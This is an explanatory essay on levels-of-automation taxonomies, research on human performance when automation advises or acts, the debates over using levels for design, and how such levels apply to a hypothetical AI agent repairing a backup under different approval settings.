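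The levels also don't allow for fractions. City News Service notes that Chinese carmakers had advertised "L2.9 smart driving". But even if a driver needed to watch the road only 90% of the time, they would have to watch it constantly, because nobody can know in advance which 10% is safe.

SAE International's 2018 edition describes its levels as "descriptive and informative rather than normative", but regulators have since attached duties to them. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published mandatory standards for Level 2 and for Levels 3 and 4, which take effect in January and July 2027. According to City News Service, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility when Level 3 and Level 4 systems are driving, so a system's level will help determine who pays after a crash.

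People also remain involved at the upper levels of driving automation. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a retrospective that SAE published for J3016's tenth anniversary, traces how the document began with common technical terms and expanded to recognise human roles. In one of these roles, remote assistance, a person in an office gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met something it cannot handle, such as unusual roadworks. The vehicle still does the driving. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the person recommends and the machine executes. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, published guidance in August 2026 on training and assessing remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

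SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists remote support and clearer wording on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 among the subjects of the last revision. SAE prepared that revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which in July 2026 still listed the joint version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as its first edition. ISO and SAE began a joint project to prepare a successor in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN. The 2021 levels remain current until it appears, and people designing scales for AI agents have used them as a model.

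### What counts as one piece of work

Level numbers can't be compared across these taxonomies because they rank different kinds of things. On the ten-level list of 2000, level 4 means that the computer suggests a single option. On Endsley and Kaber's list, it means that the person and the computer share the task and the person makes the choice. Under J3016, it means that a car needs no driver within its limits.

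Endsley and Kaber's unit is a task that passes once through the four functions. Each task in their simulation was a coloured box moving towards the centre of a screen, which the participant had to notice, plan for, choose and eliminate before it arrived. Parasuraman and colleagues rate the functions of a system, so their unit is a kind of work, such as analysing radar returns, however often the system does it. SAE's unit is a stretch of driving during which one feature is on. It can last for hours and include hundreds of separate decisions.

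Suppose a car on a motorway steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. It proposes to overtake a lorry, and changes lanes only after the driver taps the indicator to agree. On Endsley and Kaber's list, that lane change is Blended Decision Making. In the four-stage model, the decision is level 5 on the ten-level list, because the computer acts only if the person approves. Under SAE's definitions, the feature is Level 2.

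If a software update then removes the confirming tap, the car will change lanes without waiting for the driver's approval. The lane change moves up to Supervisory Control on Endsley and Kaber's list, and the decision stage moves to level 6 or 7, depending on whether the driver has time to object. The SAE level, the only one of these ratings that most buyers will have seen, stays at 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

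## How does human performance change as machines move from advising to acting?

A designer can't tell from a system's level of automation how well the person will do their part of the work. Experimenters have usually tried to find out by giving people an automated aid, letting them get used to it and then making it fail. Most found that people do better with more automation as long as it works. They have found it harder to establish how much worse people do when it fails, and whether this drop in performance occurs even when the machine only recommends actions or only when it carries them out.

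### The work that automation leaves behind

Many of these experiments test an argument Bainbridge made in 1983. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough to program. Bainbridge called it an irony that this leaves the hardest part of the job, the abnormal cases, to the people designers distrust.

The operator also has to do that part with less practice. Someone who adjusts a furnace by hand every day learns how it responds, but someone who watches a computer adjust it may touch the controls only twice a year, both times because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over when an alarm sounds doesn't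 have time to do this.

Telling the operator to watch the computer more closely does not help much. People cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator also has no good way to check its decisions as they come. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

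Bainbridge argued from earlier research and industrial experience and did not run a new experiment. Skill fades over months or years, while a person can lose track of a process within minutes. Laboratory experiments usually last a few hours, so they test how people lose track of a process much better than how they lose skill.

### Taking over from the computer

Endsley and Kiris tested the quicker loss in 1995 with a navigation task. Participants chose driving routes, some on their own and others with an expert system, a program that applies rules based on human expertise. Depending on the condition, the program advised, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or made every decision itself. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

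After the automation failed, people who had worked with it took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had also lost situation awareness, in that they still noticed the facts on the screen but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking, because people who read a finished route don't have to relate the facts to each other as they would to work one out themselves. If they are right, the loss doesn't depend on who carries out the action, so people who only read recommendations could suffer it too.

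In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested ten levels of automation with 30 people. Performance improved most when the computer took over implementing actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had not been implementing the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the selection of an option improved performance only slightly, but it lowered people's workload and raised their situation awareness. People also did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

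Higher awareness under automated selection fits poorly with Endsley and Kiris's explanation. Perhaps choosing took up attention in a fast task, so participants who no longer had to choose could watch the screen more closely. Thirty people is also a small sample for comparing ten levels. Still, the experiment links poorer recovery to automated execution rather than automated selection. This evidence suggests that a clerk would find it harder to take over from a program that pays refunds than from one that only picks the amounts.

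*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots made more tracking errors under manual control than under either kind of automation, but they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Controlling the last step seems to have kept pilots more alert, which is a reason to leave execution to a person even if the computer never fails.

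### Reporting ice or telling the pilot what to do

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied the earlier step, from giving information to recommending an action. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The pilots flew the aircraft in every group, so neither display executed anything.

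Sarter and Schroeder compared a status display, which told pilots where ice had formed on the aircraft, with a command display, which told them how to respond. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with none, and performance suffered especially among those given commands. A pilot told that ice is on the tail still has to work out a response and can check the report against how the aircraft is behaving, whereas a pilot given an instruction can follow it without making that check. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

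Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in a task unrelated to flying. Eighteen people decided how to engage targets in a simulated military command post. They used one aid that organised information and three that recommended decisions, and the experimenters varied how often the aids were right. Reliable aids of all kinds made people faster. When the aids were usually right, mistakes by the three decision aids reduced people's accuracy more than mistakes by the information aid did. With the less reliable aids, wrong information and wrong recommendations both made performance worse.

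The difference between the two reliability conditions suggests that people became complacent about the more reliable aids. A recommendation also gives people less to check against than organised information does. For example, a clerk who sees a customer's photograph beside the order record may notice that they show different lamps, but can't make that comparison if shown only "refund £40".

These two experiments measured automation bias, in which people follow bad advice from an aid that is still running. Endsley and Kiris studied a different problem, the difficulty of managing without an aid that has stopped. An advisory system can cause either one.

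### Putting 18 experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments from 1990 onwards that had compared at least two amounts of automation. The tasks included process control, air traffic control, flying, and directing uncrewed aircraft. The 18 included Endsley and Kiris's experiment on navigation, Endsley and Kaber's on boxes, Sarter and Schroeder's on icing, and Rovira's on targets.

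To compare such different systems, they ranked each one by its degree of automation, which rises when automation covers later stages or reaches higher levels within a stage. An aid that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses it. The measure cannot rank every pair of systems. If one aid diagnoses faults completely and another gives a rough diagnosis with a few suggested repairs, the first has a higher level at an early stage, but the second reaches a later stage. None of the 18 experiments involved that kind of comparison.

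Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by performance, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares how often the more automated condition in each pair scored higher with how often it scored lower. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition always scored higher, −1 if it always scored lower, and 0 if there was no overall tendency.

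Suppose an experiment finds that people do significantly better with high automation than with low or medium automation, which don't differ significantly from each other. Two of the three comparisons then favour more automation and one is a tie, which gives a tau of about 0.82 after the usual correction for ties. Tau would be the same whether high automation saved two seconds or two minutes.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with more automation | No clear relation | Fell with more automation |
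|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The gain in routine performance is the most secure result. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and only one experiment showed the opposite trend. Recovery after a breakdown got worse with more automation, but only five of the nine experiments showed this decline. The workload result is weaker still, because its test statistic of −1.28 fell short of the −1.36 cut-off given in the same table.

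Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that helps people while it stands, but the taller it is, the more damage it does when it falls. The clearest case among the 18 was a study by Li, Wickens and colleagues in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. More automation led to the pool's largest gain in routine performance, largest drop in workload and largest loss of situation awareness.

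Results for situation awareness varied much more across the whole pool, from strong losses to moderate gains. This may be partly because some experimenters stopped the task and asked people what was going on, while others counted mistakes that suggested a person had lost track. How people use the attention they save probably matters too. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review that pooled driving studies, drivers lose situation awareness compared with manual driving if they take up tasks unrelated to driving. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver still has to attend to the road. A highly automated car lets the driver look away, which gives them more opportunity to lose track.

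### Where the trade-off gets worse

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for factors that sharpened the trade-off. Differences in participants' expertise, the number of tasks they handled at once and display design did not explain when it was sharper. But it was sharper in the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of the line between analysing information and selecting an action. In these, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery after a breakdown.

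The boundary therefore lies between the second and third stages of automation, before the machine executes anything. A refund program that finds the order, the photograph and the relevant paragraph of the returns policy has not crossed it, but one that displays "refund £40" has, even if it has no connection to the payment system. A shop that stops at level 4 of the short ten-level list to keep its clerks in control would already have accepted much of the decline in their performance.

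Onnasch and colleagues explain the boundary with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. A clerk who works out a refund has to think about the customer, the damage and the policy, and will know something about all three if the program stops working, whereas a clerk who has only read the amounts will have to start from the beginning.

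The figure of −0.90 needs more caution than its size suggests. They looked for the boundary after seeing the results. Only two of the six experiments had a score for recovery, −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The measure also counted only complete breakdowns, when people had to carry on by hand, so it left out the harm from wrong commands in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment and from wrong recommendations in Rovira's, both among the six.

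The comparison also grouped recommending with executing, so it can show that something gets worse once automation goes beyond analysis, but not how much of the harm comes from advice and how much from action. The ice and targeting experiments are better evidence for the effect of advice, because the machines in them only advised and people still made serious mistakes. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that execution adds further harm when the person has to take over. Much of the harm, but probably not all of it, seems to come from recommendation.

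### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning count only four experiments with anyone else, and in one of those the military participants worked outside their own expertise. They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it holds in a cockpit or a nuclear control room.

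The four experiments with non-students give the trade-off little support. More automation improved routine performance in Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots, made it worse in one study of military personnel, and had no clear effect in the other two. It had no clear effect on situation awareness in any of the three that measured it. But only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested how people recovered after a complete breakdown, and it found no effect. At most, these results show that hardly anyone had tested the trade-off on experts, so the meta-analysis's own check on whether expertise mattered could not have been very informative.

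Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had evidence of their own from nuclear plant simulators. Their 2018 presentation slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalyse four studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the performance data, video and simulator logs for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected decline did not occur. The study was designed to vary staffing, displays, scenario difficulty and how openly the automation showed its workings, so it does not cleanly compare more automation with less.

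Two experiments from 2002 made that comparison. Both used computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task and can carry out some of its steps. In the first, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, with no measurable change in their workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. The slides describe the participants both as mostly engineers and as licensed operators, so it is unclear whether the result applies to professionals.

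*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is based on the second experiment. Licensed crews ran realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, though it should have fallen if the lumberjack effect applied. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

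The rise in situation awareness was borderline on the overall test (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), although a narrower test for a steady upward trend showed a large effect. In support of the lumberjack effect, however, operators reported more difficulties from being out of the loop as automation increased (F(3,63) = 5.12). Operators thus felt less involved while their measured performance stayed the same, which could mean that their self-reports were inaccurate or that the performance measures missed an effect.

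### Which system failed?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system and the fault was a valve that would not close, while the procedure software kept working.

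This is the strongest of the five objections in the reply, because it changes what the result means. Software that helps crews deal with faults should help them more as it does more, provided it keeps working. Good performance with a stuck valve may show the automation helping as its designers intended. A test of the lumberjack effect would have made the software skip a step or recommend the wrong one.

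Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure in their slides, saying that it responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in an earlier experiment on teamwork. This shows that the measure detects something about operators' understanding, but Wickens and colleagues have a fair point that it doesn't test whether operators know the plant's current state.

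The other objections concern the strength of the evidence. The experiment had eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to reveal a moderate effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not report the smallest effect they could have detected. They gave little weight to the operators' own ratings. They also had no measure of routine performance, so they couldn't compare a gain in normal work with a loss during failures. Their papers are confusing on this last point, because in 2018 they classified a null result for task performance, apparently from the same experiment, as routine performance, but in 2020 they presented it as performance during failures.

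Wickens and colleagues also conceded that the meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they called the question open. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection, accused their critics of a misrepresentation and stood by their warning to system designers.

Both sides claimed more than their evidence supports. The meta-analysis shows that people with brief training tend to do worse after a sudden breakdown if they have had more automation, but it doesn't establish how much worse. Its critics are right that this is weak evidence of how a professional crew would behave. The nuclear experiment gives some reassurance that trained crews can use highly automated procedures and still handle a fault in the plant, but not that they can cope when the software itself gives a wrong instruction, such as opening the wrong valve.

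Neither side has tested the slower loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. The students had little skill to lose, and the licensed operators already had years of practice when they entered the simulator. Their performance may be a poor guide to how operators would perform after spending those years watching the software do the work.

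## Are levels of automation a sound basis for design?

The nuclear experiments led some researchers to doubt that levels predict how professionals will perform. Other critics argued that even if levels do predict performance, designers should stop relying on them because they lead designers to ask the wrong questions. This dispute ran from about 2002 to 2020, before AI agents were widely used. The critics have a strong case against the ten-level list as a design method, and some of their objections also apply to the four-stage model.

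### Automating one step changes the others

Engineers nicknamed the Fitts list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in their 2002 article "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?", objected to the idea that a designer can hand one step of a job to a machine without changing the rest. Johnson and colleagues call this idea the substitution myth and argue that levels of automation reinforce it.

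The lamp refund illustrates this. Before the shop had a program, a clerk read the complaint, looked at the photograph and picked an amount. If a program picks the amount instead, the clerk has to check it, explain the program's decisions to angry customers, and notice when the program keeps making the same mistake. The clerk may also stop studying the photographs, since nothing on the screen requires it. The shop has automated one task and created three or four new ones, none of which appears on the ten-level list.

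Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this objection when they proposed the four-stage model in 2000. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and gave that as a reason to choose levels carefully. The objection is therefore fair to a designer who simply picks one of the ten levels, but less fair to one who follows their procedure and revises each level based on its effects on people.

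### Attention to the machine

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy. Several organisations had told the task force how a set of levels could guide new designs, but its members, who included retired senior officers, technologists and academics, found the definitions irrelevant to the department's real problems. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the report at length and supports it.

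The task force worried about development plans that treated the levels as milestones, as if a drone could advance from level 4 to level 6 in three years. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and that people and computers can split the work differently for each one. No single level describes a drone that holds its altitude without help, suggests a route for its operator to approve, and leaves the operator to identify what the camera sees. Giving the machine more independence also may not improve the mission if the operator can't tell what it is doing.

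Bradshaw and colleagues propose two scales instead of one: self-sufficiency (a machine's ability) and self-directedness (its freedom), the two meanings of autonomy described earlier. A machine with more freedom than ability invites over-trust, and one with more ability than freedom is underused. Their example of underuse is NASA's early Mars rovers. NASA feared the cost of a failure, so a large team of engineers directed them closely and never fully used the rovers' ability to act alone.

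A machine whose freedom matches its ability can still cause trouble if nobody can follow its actions. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a machine that can't explain what it is doing, or say when it will finish, as especially frustrating to work with. They suggest that a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with others would cause similar trouble in a group under pressure.

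A defender of levels could accept most of the task force's recommendation. The task force described the levels as "often incorrectly interpreted", and Sheridan and Verplank had confined them to a single decision step, so the original scale does not assign one level to a whole drone. The defender could then blame the people who used a descriptive scale as a plan, rather than the scale itself.

This reply doesn't help a designer who uses the levels correctly and still has to decide how people and machines should work together. Jamieson and Skraaning faced such decisions when they helped plan the operation of highly automated nuclear plants. They had to consider whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to an agent privately or the whole crew should hear. They found no useful guidance on either question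 in research on levels. Two control rooms could have the same level of automation for every function and still differ in whether the whole crew hears that a pump has stopped.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues also object that levels help only to compare designs that already exist. A designer can build a level 5 system, test it, build a level 6 system and compare the results, but the level numbers don't show what either system needs. They propose interdependence analysis, a method that starts from what the people and machines in a job need from one another.

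The designer breaks the job into steps and writes down four things for each:

- what the person does;
- what the person depends on the machine for;
- what the machine does;
- what the machine depends on the person for.

When a person approves an action, for example, they depend on the machine for a proposal, the reasons for it and some indication of the machine's confidence. The machine depends on the person for the approval and any limits on its actions. For the reporting step, the machine needs information about whom to tell, when and how.

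The designer then separates hard dependencies, which must be met for the job to continue, from soft ones, which only make it go better. A machine that can't act without approval has a hard dependency on the person. A progress report is usually a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues have observed that support for soft dependencies distinguishes great teams from good ones. A designer who thinks only about levels could easily leave out that support, because the job can continue without it.

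In a 2017 article, Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich set three requirements for people and machines that work together: observability, predictability and directability. They used the example of a robot that plans its own footsteps. Such a robot might have to cross a pile of rubble while an operator watches through its cameras.

| Requirement | Meaning | What the footstep planner could provide |
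|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and intentions | A picture of the rubble with every planned footstep marked on it |
| Predictability | Each party can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it | Similar footsteps on similar ground, and no change of route without warning |
| Directability | Each party can influence what the other does | A way for the operator to move one footstep without discarding the whole plan |

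One version of the robot might display "path found" above an "approve" button. Another might show all its planned footsteps and let the operator move them before approving. Both are at level 5 of the short list because both wait for approval. But the first operator can only accept or refuse the path, while the second can see that the fourth step would land on a loose block and move that step.

The operator also depends on the robot. The operator may recognise the loose block, but the robot can better calculate whether it would keep its balance with its foot somewhere else. A good design would have the robot check the operator's change and warn of a likely fall. Both then contribute to the finished path, so it is hard to say which of them chose it.

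The method can also show what people lose when a designer raises the level of automation. Johnson and colleagues consider a computer that finds the options and waits for a person to request a selection. If the computer stops waiting, the person loses a chance to direct it and no longer sees the options. A ranking would show this change only as a higher number, but the method identifies both losses, which the designer could compensate for, perhaps by displaying the options while the computer proceeds.

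Sheridan points out in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original scale was never meant as design guidance. He gave a broader reply in a 2018 commentary, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. He doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Johnson and colleagues had complained that levels leave designers with nothing better than trial and error, but Sheridan's answer suggests that any other method would leave them in the same position.

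Sheridan's doubt applies to interdependence analysis as much as to levels. Johnson and colleagues claim that interdependence has a great deal of predictive power, but their 2011 article supports this with a hypothetical example and no experiment. The method lists what a person might need to see or change, but it doesn't show which items are worth the effort. An operator who has to inspect all two hundred footsteps may take longer to get the robot across the rubble than one who trusts the planner, without making the crossing any safer. Still, the list is more useful to an engineer than a label like "level 5".

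### Separating control from automation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a one-dimensional scale from human control to computer automation makes designers think they must give up some of one to get more of the other. He admits that one of his own books printed such a scale. He proposes a grid with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so that a product can be high on both.

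His most detailed example is a device that gives pain medicine to patients who have had surgery or have severe cancer. The four designs below do the same job, but each belongs in a different quarter of the grid.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also prevents overdoses and explains its limits. |
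| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. | The device chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. |

The sensors in the bottom right design can't measure how much pain the patient feels, and that is a good reason to keep the trigger. Shneiderman usually aims for the top right, where his design adds a hospital centre whose staff monitor hundreds of devices and review their records. But he doesn't want every machine there. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a person who plays the piano for pleasure wouldn't want a machine to take over.

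Phone cameras fit his argument well. The camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer chooses the picture and can tap the screen if the focus lands on a bush instead of a face. A phone camera automates more than an old manual camera, but the photographer can still get the intended picture, and probably does so more often.

The ten-level list fits such products badly because it measures the amount of automation by who has the final say over one decision. For a single decision, though, more automation often does mean less human control. When the refund program moves from level 5 to level 7, the clerk loses the power to refuse a payment. Shneiderman's own examples include interlocks that deliberately take control away, such as the one that makes flights safer by preventing pilots from using reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates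 that the plane is on the ground.

The camera and the pain device avoid the trade-off by dividing the job between user and machine. With the pain device, the patient decides when to ask for a dose and the machine sets the amount. This can work very well, but the patient has still lost control over the amount. Shneiderman's objection is therefore stronger against assigning one level to a whole product than against assigning a level to a single decision.

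Shneiderman's grid also doesn't specify whose control it measures. The hospital centre gives staff more control over the pain device but may give the patient less, and the grid has only one axis for both. He lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a subject for future research. Until they exist, two designers could put the same device in different quarters of the grid and have no way to determine who is right.

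Critics of levels disagree about what should replace them. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to become better team players, while Shneiderman argues that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". In practice, though, both want people to be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it, and both keep people responsible for the results.

### Kaber's defence and the replies of 2018

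In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber, who had helped create one of the ten-level taxonomies, along with commentaries from both sides of the debate. Kaber acknowledged several complaints, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for what a system does. But he defended levels as "handy" and, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, argued against discarding them until something better was available. He wanted more detailed models and better experiments.

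Endsley titled her commentary "Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design". Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, explain that position in more detail and present the level as one of several design choices. The designer decides which function to automate, how much of it and when, and the level for a given task can change as needs change. This is the most convincing defence of levels, because designers have to make that choice whatever method they prefer. An engineer who completes an interdependence analysis for the walking robot still has to decide whether the robot waits for approval before it takes a step.

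In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends levels, arguing that they help predict performance. He says that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's worries about its use in design. The main evidence for the model is the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which has the weaknesses already described.

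Jamieson and Skraaning reject both of Kaber's reasons. They ask "how handy can models of poor predictive value be?", and argue that a bad theory doesn't become acceptable because nobody has a better one. They also doubt that more detailed models would help, because these need large amounts of data on human performance. They quote Price's 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would. They mock Kaber's description of the modelling of levels as a young field, calling it "a 65-year old infancy", but they count from the Fitts list of 1951. The ten-level scale was only about 40 years old at the time.

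Their best evidence comes from several airlines whose policies at first defined levels of cockpit automation in a strict order. A report for the US aviation regulator found that, after some experience, these airlines decided that the definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

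At an oil industry workshop on automated drilling in September 2014, software architect Clinton Chapman said that a technical group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the audience found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This informal poll is weak evidence, and petroleum engineers have a version of the scale in their own reference wiki. But some of the audience knew the idea well, having studied two of the best-known scales for months.

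Kaber pointed to SAE's driving levels as a success. They are in use, and regulators have attached duties to them, which shows that they help people classify cars and assign responsibility. It doesn't show that they help with design, since a carmaker can know that its system is Level 3 without knowing how to wake a sleeping driver.

### Do four stages solve the problem?

The four-stage model addresses the complaint that one number hides too much. The drone that holds its altitude and leaves identification to its operator gets different levels for different functions, which is much closer to what the Defense Science Board's task force wanted. The model also includes a design procedure, which the ten-level list lacks.

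Shneiderman thinks the model's underlying message is that "the goal is full automation/autonomy". This seems unfair, since the procedure can lead a designer to lower the level of automation, as it did in the earlier hospital example. His complaint about the single axis still partly applies, because each stage has its own line from manual to automatic. But a designer can leave the decision to a person while automating the other three stages, so the model allows some of the combinations he wants.

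The objection about joint work still holds almost entirely. Johnson and colleagues argue that dividing activities into four types shows that the differences between them matter but ignores how the activities depend on one another. Suppose the second walking robot displayed its footsteps but didn't let the operator move them. It would have the same four levels as the robot that displays only "path found", because each machine does the same share of the sensing, analysing, deciding and walking. The profile can't show that only the operator who sees the footsteps can spot the loose block.

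The substitution objection still applies in a weaker form. The procedure's main criteria, such as loss of skill, all concern changes in the person. It doesn't require the designer to list new tasks, such as explaining a refund that the clerk didn't choose. A careful designer might discover these while estimating workload, but could just as easily miss them.

Christopher Miller's argument in the 2018 exchange applies to both schemes. Miller (2017) argues that relationships between people and machines vary continuously and in many ways, so any set of levels groups different relationships together and treats them as the same. His counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter, which might move obvious junk without telling anyone, put a warning on a doubtful message and leave the decision to the reader, and let everything else through. Such a filter can act alone on one message and only advise on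 the next, at the same stage. Miller holds that a single level misrepresents it even when that level describes only one stage of one component.

A designer could respond by giving each kind of message its own profile, as the shop did when it set different levels for refunds above and below £50. This works for two or three categories, but with dozens the designer has a detailed description of one product that offers little help with the next. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that the more hierarchies researchers add to fit particular cases, the fewer general predictions they can offer.

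Two of the defences are also hard to combine. Supporters of the four-stage model can correctly say that the 2000 version was never meant to yield one number. But the evidence that levels predict performance comes from the degree of automation, which combines the stages and levels into a single ranking. Designers who rely on that evidence are therefore using one dimension again. If they keep the four levels separate, they have much less evidence about how each one affects the person.

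## What level of automation is a software agent?

The taxonomies assign a level to a decision, a function or a stretch of driving. During a single job, an AI agent makes many decisions, returns to the same functions several times, and may finish before anyone looks at its work. The following task is an invented example.

A company's nightly backup has started to fail because the disk is full. A developer asks an agent to repair the backup and free some disk space. The agent reads the error logs, searches the web for the error message and proposes a plan with five lines:

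- change the backup so that it copies only what has changed since the last full copy, instead of copying everything every night;
- test the new arrangement;
- delete old snapshots, which are saved copies of the disk at a particular moment;
- publish the change to the company's servers;
- tell the team.

It then edits the configuration, runs the tests, sends a second agent to list old snapshots, deletes forty of them, publishes the change and messages the team.

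The developer could run this agent in three settings: approve every tool call, approve only the plan, or approve nothing. The table gives each step's stage in the four-stage model and its level on the short ten-level list. The levels are for software that displays each step as it finishes. If the developer had to open a log to see what the agent had done, the steps rated 7 would be rated 8.

| Step | Stage | Approve every tool call | Approve the plan only | Approve nothing |
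|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error logs | Acquiring information | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Searches the web | Acquiring information | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Proposes a plan | Analysing information and selecting a decision | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Edits the configuration | Carrying out the action | 5 | 5 as part of the plan, 7 as a single call | 7 |
| Runs tests | Carrying out an action to acquire information | 5 | 5 as part of the plan, 7 as a single call | 7 |
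| Sends a second agent to list old snapshots | Carrying out an action to acquire information | 5 for sending it, unclear for what it then does | 7, because the plan did not mention a second agent | 7 |
| Deletes forty snapshots | Selecting a decision and carrying it out | 5 | 5 for deleting old snapshots, 7 for picking these forty | 7 |
| Publishes the change | Carrying out the action | 5 | 5 as part of the plan, 7 as a single call | 7 |
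| Messages the team | Carrying out the action | 5 | 5 as part of the plan, 7 as a single call | 7 |

In the strictest setting, the plan is only at level 4. Even if the developer likes the plan, every later call still needs its own approval.

The table has no row for the diagnosis. The model has to infer from the logs that full copies have filled the disk, and everything it does afterwards depends on that inference. No permission prompt appears, because the model makes the inference without calling a tool. A developer who approves every call therefore approves the reading and the editing, but is never asked to approve the reasoning that connects them.

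### Tool call, plan or session?

If the developer approved only the plan, the deletion has at least three defensible ratings. As a tool call, it is level 7, because the agent picked forty snapshots, deleted them and then displayed the result. As part of the plan, it is level 5, because the developer had agreed to delete old snapshots. Over the whole session, the developer chose the goal of freeing disk space and the machine carried it out. That resembles Batch Processing, level 3 on Endsley and Kaber's list, and has no equivalent on the short list.

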